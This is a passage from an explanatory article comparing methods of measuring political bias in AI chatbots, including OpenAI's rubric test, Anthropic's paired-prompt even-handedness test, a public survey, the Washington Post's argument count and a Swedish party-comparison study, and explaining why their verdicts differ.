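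In a third experiment, the models wrote the listener's reply to a joke. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well the listener took the joke, how sensitive the listener was to possible offence, and how well the reply suited the character. Its ratings agreed well with people's on acceptance and sensitivity, but poorly on character consistency. A reader can see whether the listener laughed or objected, but deciding whether a reply suits an elderly Hindu woman depends on the rater's own idea of elderly Hindu women, which may be a stereotype.

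### Five measures of political bias

BBQ's method doesn't work for "Should taxes be higher?", because no missing fact would settle the question. The main tests of political bias instead check single answers for faults, compare the answers a model gives to opposing requests, survey the public, record whose arguments appear, or compare models with political parties.

#### Looking for faults in single answers

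OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, five with different political slants on each of 100 topics. The questions about the border range from one that begins "Why are we funding racist border militarization" to one that claims there is an invasion, with a neutral question about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests in the middle. Evaluators can then see how a model's answers change with the user's politics.

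The judge is GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. It lists the problems it finds under five headings, scores each heading, and then gives a final score from 0 to 1. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of bias | How it might appear in an answer to the "invasion" question |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | The answer puts "invaded" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | "Yes, and the politicians who allowed it have betrayed you" |
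| Personal political expression | "I think troops belong at the border" |
| Asymmetric coverage | The answer describes strain on border towns but leaves out people seeking asylum |
| Political refusal | "I can't discuss immigration" |

Coverage counts as asymmetric only if the user didn't ask for one side, and a refusal counts only if it isn't justified under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

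OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering only one side and escalating the user's language.

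These scores are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers don't score zero. If the references averaged 0.05, for example, nearly half of GPT-4o's 0.107 would come from the strictness of the rubric. Comparing models under the same rubric is safer.

OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers to non-political requests, such as those for recipes and computer code. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations on its Claude.ai app touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT is similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

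#### Comparing answers to opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, analysis and humour.

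Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three criteria. The first is even-handedness, meaning whether both requests got helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores poorly on this. The second is whether the response acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is whether the model refuses.

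Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged the other side much less often. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46% of responses. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the opposing case.

The comparison between companies is only approximate, because Anthropic ran its own models with the Claude.ai system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

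The model graders agreed with each other more often than people did. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same even-handedness verdict as GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and as Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people agreed on 85% in a similar test. However, most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs, roughly the average for the six models, would agree on 82%. On that assumption, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.56 for 92% agreement and only 0.17 for 85%. The second figure is rough because the people may have passed a different share, but it suggests that they often had different ideas of what even-handed means. Models that share training data and a rubric could agree on an idea that many of those people would reject.

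When GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, its even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, and Anthropic examined the disagreements by hand. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Both graders had the same instructions, so the criterion could be read in two ways, as emphasising either a neutral tone or equal substance. Claude's grades came from token probabilities and GPT-5's from its written verdicts, so their pass marks couldn't be matched exactly, which may have added to the gap.

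Later Claude models scored higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October the company announced 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs were used for the October result, which grader scored them, or the margin of error.

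The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two Claude models it tested passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 90%, so this test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99% from the original test. A 99% pass rate also leaves the original test little room to measure improvement.

#### Surveying the public

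Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked the public to judge political bias in models' answers. In their survey, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, including one widely used model that they saw as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

Perceived slant depends partly on the reader's own politics, since a centrist answer can look left-wing to someone on the right. But many Democrats also saw a left lean, so readers' politics are a much weaker explanation for the result than if only Republicans had seen it.

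When Hall and colleagues instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as more neutral. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. The measure is therefore useful to a company that wants users from both parties to trust its product. But hedging can raise an answer's score even if it makes the answer less informative. The researchers caution that perceived slant is only one of several things that companies and policymakers should consider.

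#### Recording whose arguments appear

In its June 2026 test, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

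| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's result is striking because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles. All of Claude's other answers included both sides, as did 93% of Gemini's.

This is an easy question for a rater, who only has to recognise an argument and know which side uses it. In a later check, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the *Post* on 178 of 180 labels. But each of the six models answered only 30 questions, so Claude's 43% is 13 answers. If those questions are a sample of the political questions people might ask, the true figure could plausibly be between 27% and 61%.

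The method also ignores how much weight an answer gives each side. A generous rater might count "Some people support the death penalty, but it is cruel, costly and irreversible" as presenting both sides, although few supporters would call it balanced.

#### Comparing models with political parties

A left-right scale may be too coarse for countries with many parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) compared six models with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and speeches, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. This produced just over 148,000 texts.

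Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five levels, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with refusals as a separate category. The researchers converted the levels to a scale from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each model and proposal. On introducing a third legal gender, 74 of Grok's texts took one of the five levels:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 + 17 × (−1) + 20 × (−2)) / 74 = −0.46.

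Voter guides had already placed the parties on the same scale for 97 of the proposals. On this proposal, Grok was 0.54 points from the Liberals (−1), 1.54 from the Social Democrats (−2) and 2.46 from the Greens (+2).

Across all 97 proposals, the Social Democrats were on average the closest party to every model, at a distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. It also took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender.

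Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) overstates how definite the study's result is, because a model that supports ten radical left-wing proposals and ten radical right-wing ones can look centrist on average.

The distance measure also favours parties that state their views mildly. The voter guides gave parties only the positions −2, −1, +1 and +2, so a completely neutral model would be one point from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and two points from one that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT gave mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so the parties closest to it may be those with the mildest answers, regardless of their politics.

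The wording of the requests also matters. The study's example of a neutral request, to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", invites support. That could help explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal when the request was neutral, and Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that wording and the choice of proposals may have contributed. The best way to guard against this problem is to include proposals that point in opposite directions. Grok leaned against a third legal gender and strongly in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, and a general habit of agreeing can't explain both.

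The researchers also planned to have two people check 540 of Gemini's labels, but had not finished when they published the results.

### Why the verdicts differ

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Two months later, the *Post* found that 43% of Opus 4.8's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The model had changed slightly between the tests, but the same model could get both results.

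Anthropic's test measures how well a model serves users who have already chosen a side, while the *Post*'s test measured which side the model presents to a user who hasn't. A model that argues both sides equally well on request can still favour one when the user hasn't chosen. If one user asks for an essay against the death penalty and another asks for one in favour, a model that writes two equally good essays passes Anthropic's test on that topic, even if neither essay mentions the other side. If a third user asks whether the country should keep the death penalty, and the same model replies in 30 words that innocent people might die, it fails the *Post*'s test.

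The restrictions in the *Post*'s test also raised its figures. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a writer on the forum LessWrong reran the test on two models and removed the restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
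| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The *Post*'s other instructions concerned style, such as writing at a ninth-grade level and not giving "the essay" a title. The writer suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, though the experiments were too small to confirm it. Questions were removed as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For example, this rule removed a question about using the military to conquer territory for resources, because most Republicans don't want to do that.

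A balanced answer can fit within the 30-word limit. "Supporters say the death penalty delivers justice for the worst murders. Opponents say it risks killing innocent people and may not deter crime" takes 23 words, and Gemini gave similarly balanced answers nearly every time. The limit shows which argument a model gives when it responds as if only one will fit. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about the longer answers most users see.

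Removing the restrictions left some of the slant. The writer had two newer models rescore the answers to the remaining questions for any preference between the sides, and checked some of the scores by hand. GPT-5.5 favored the left at least slightly in 72.6% of its answers, and Claude in 29.5%, although all of Claude's answers presented both sides. The judges came from the same two companies as the models they scored, so human ratings would be better evidence. But the result fits the survey by Hall and colleagues, in which people also saw a left lean.

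GPT-5.5's results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's test than Claude's are with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's rubric explicitly penalises one-sided coverage when the user hasn't asked for it. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions, yet about a third of GPT-5.5's answers gave only the left's arguments even without the *Post*'s instructions. OpenAI tested earlier GPT-5 models on different questions, which may explain part of the difference, and running both tests on the same model would show how much.

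Results from different countries can also conflict because each country has its own political centre. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models in a similar US study were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model that favours public health insurance is on the left in the United States but closer to the middle in Sweden, where taxes are higher and public services are more extensive.

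The task matters too. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study by Stephanie Brandl and colleagues in which popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Unlike a request for a speech about the euro, this question forces a choice between parties. It is also rare, appearing in about 0.01% of the US conversations that Anthropic analysed.

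The choice of measure can have legal and commercial consequences. A US executive order of July 2025 calls for the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Anthropic published the results of its new automated test that November, and Roytburg (2025) linked the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. Claude would easily qualify as neutral by Anthropic's measure, but by the *Post*'s measure, only Gemini would come close among the six models the newspaper tested.

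### What the measures assume

**Equal treatment can be unhelpful.** A model that refuses every political request treats both sides the same, and so does one that always replies that the issue is complicated. Anthropic tries to prevent this by requiring helpful answers to both requests in a pair and reporting refusals separately. Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, Opus 4.1 5% and Grok 4 almost never. But refusal rates don't include evasive answers, and GPT-5 passed some of those when it was the grader. An evaluator can check whether a grader rewards evasion by seeing if it passes pairs in which both answers are polite and empty.

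**Perceived slant may reflect facts.** If good evidence shows that tariffs raise prices, an accurate answer will help whichever party opposes tariffs. The LessWrong writer points out that Republicans used to cite this evidence themselves, so the same answer that once sounded conservative may now sound left-wing. Hall and colleagues doubt that facts explain their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values and people from both parties saw the slant. That argument is fairly convincing for the overall pattern, but it doesn't establish whether a model is biased on any single topic.

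An evaluator can ask raters to mark the sentence that made an answer seem slanted, then check whether it is true. The evaluator should count a false sentence as an error. Even if the sentence is true, the answer may be biased because of what it leaves out, as in the Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty, which never mentioned victims' families.

**Tests of equal treatment assume that both sides have equal merit.** A pair of prompts might ask for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and the evidence that they don't. A model could supply equally strong evidence for both only by inventing some or withholding some. The *Post*'s question about conquering territory raises a similar problem about values. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the US economy, and the test counted this towards the model's balance. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning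 positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would have treated facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

Evaluators can leave such topics out, but then they have to decide which topics deserve two sides. The LessWrong writer's 30% rule is transparent and easy to apply. But it relies on public opinion, so a falsehood that enough people believe would qualify for equal treatment. The best approach is probably to use such a rule only for questions of value and to score factual questions against the evidence.

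**Companies grade their models by their own standards.** OpenAI's rubric follows its Model Spec, and Anthropic trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and engagement, which its test rewards. A high score therefore mainly shows that the training worked, though it isn't dishonest for a company to test what it trains for. Ceren Budak, a researcher quoted in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), wants companies to be clearer about the values they build into their systems, so that people know what they are using.

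Publishing the test helps outsiders judge the standard. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, while OpenAI's article gives only a simplified outline of the grader's instructions. Using Anthropic's materials, outsiders could have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans grade the same 200 pairs, a check that neither company has reported. If both groups passed about 95% of Claude's pairs, its score would be much more convincing. If Democrats passed 95% and Republicans 70%, the average of 82.5% would describe neither group, and the evaluator should report the two figures separately.
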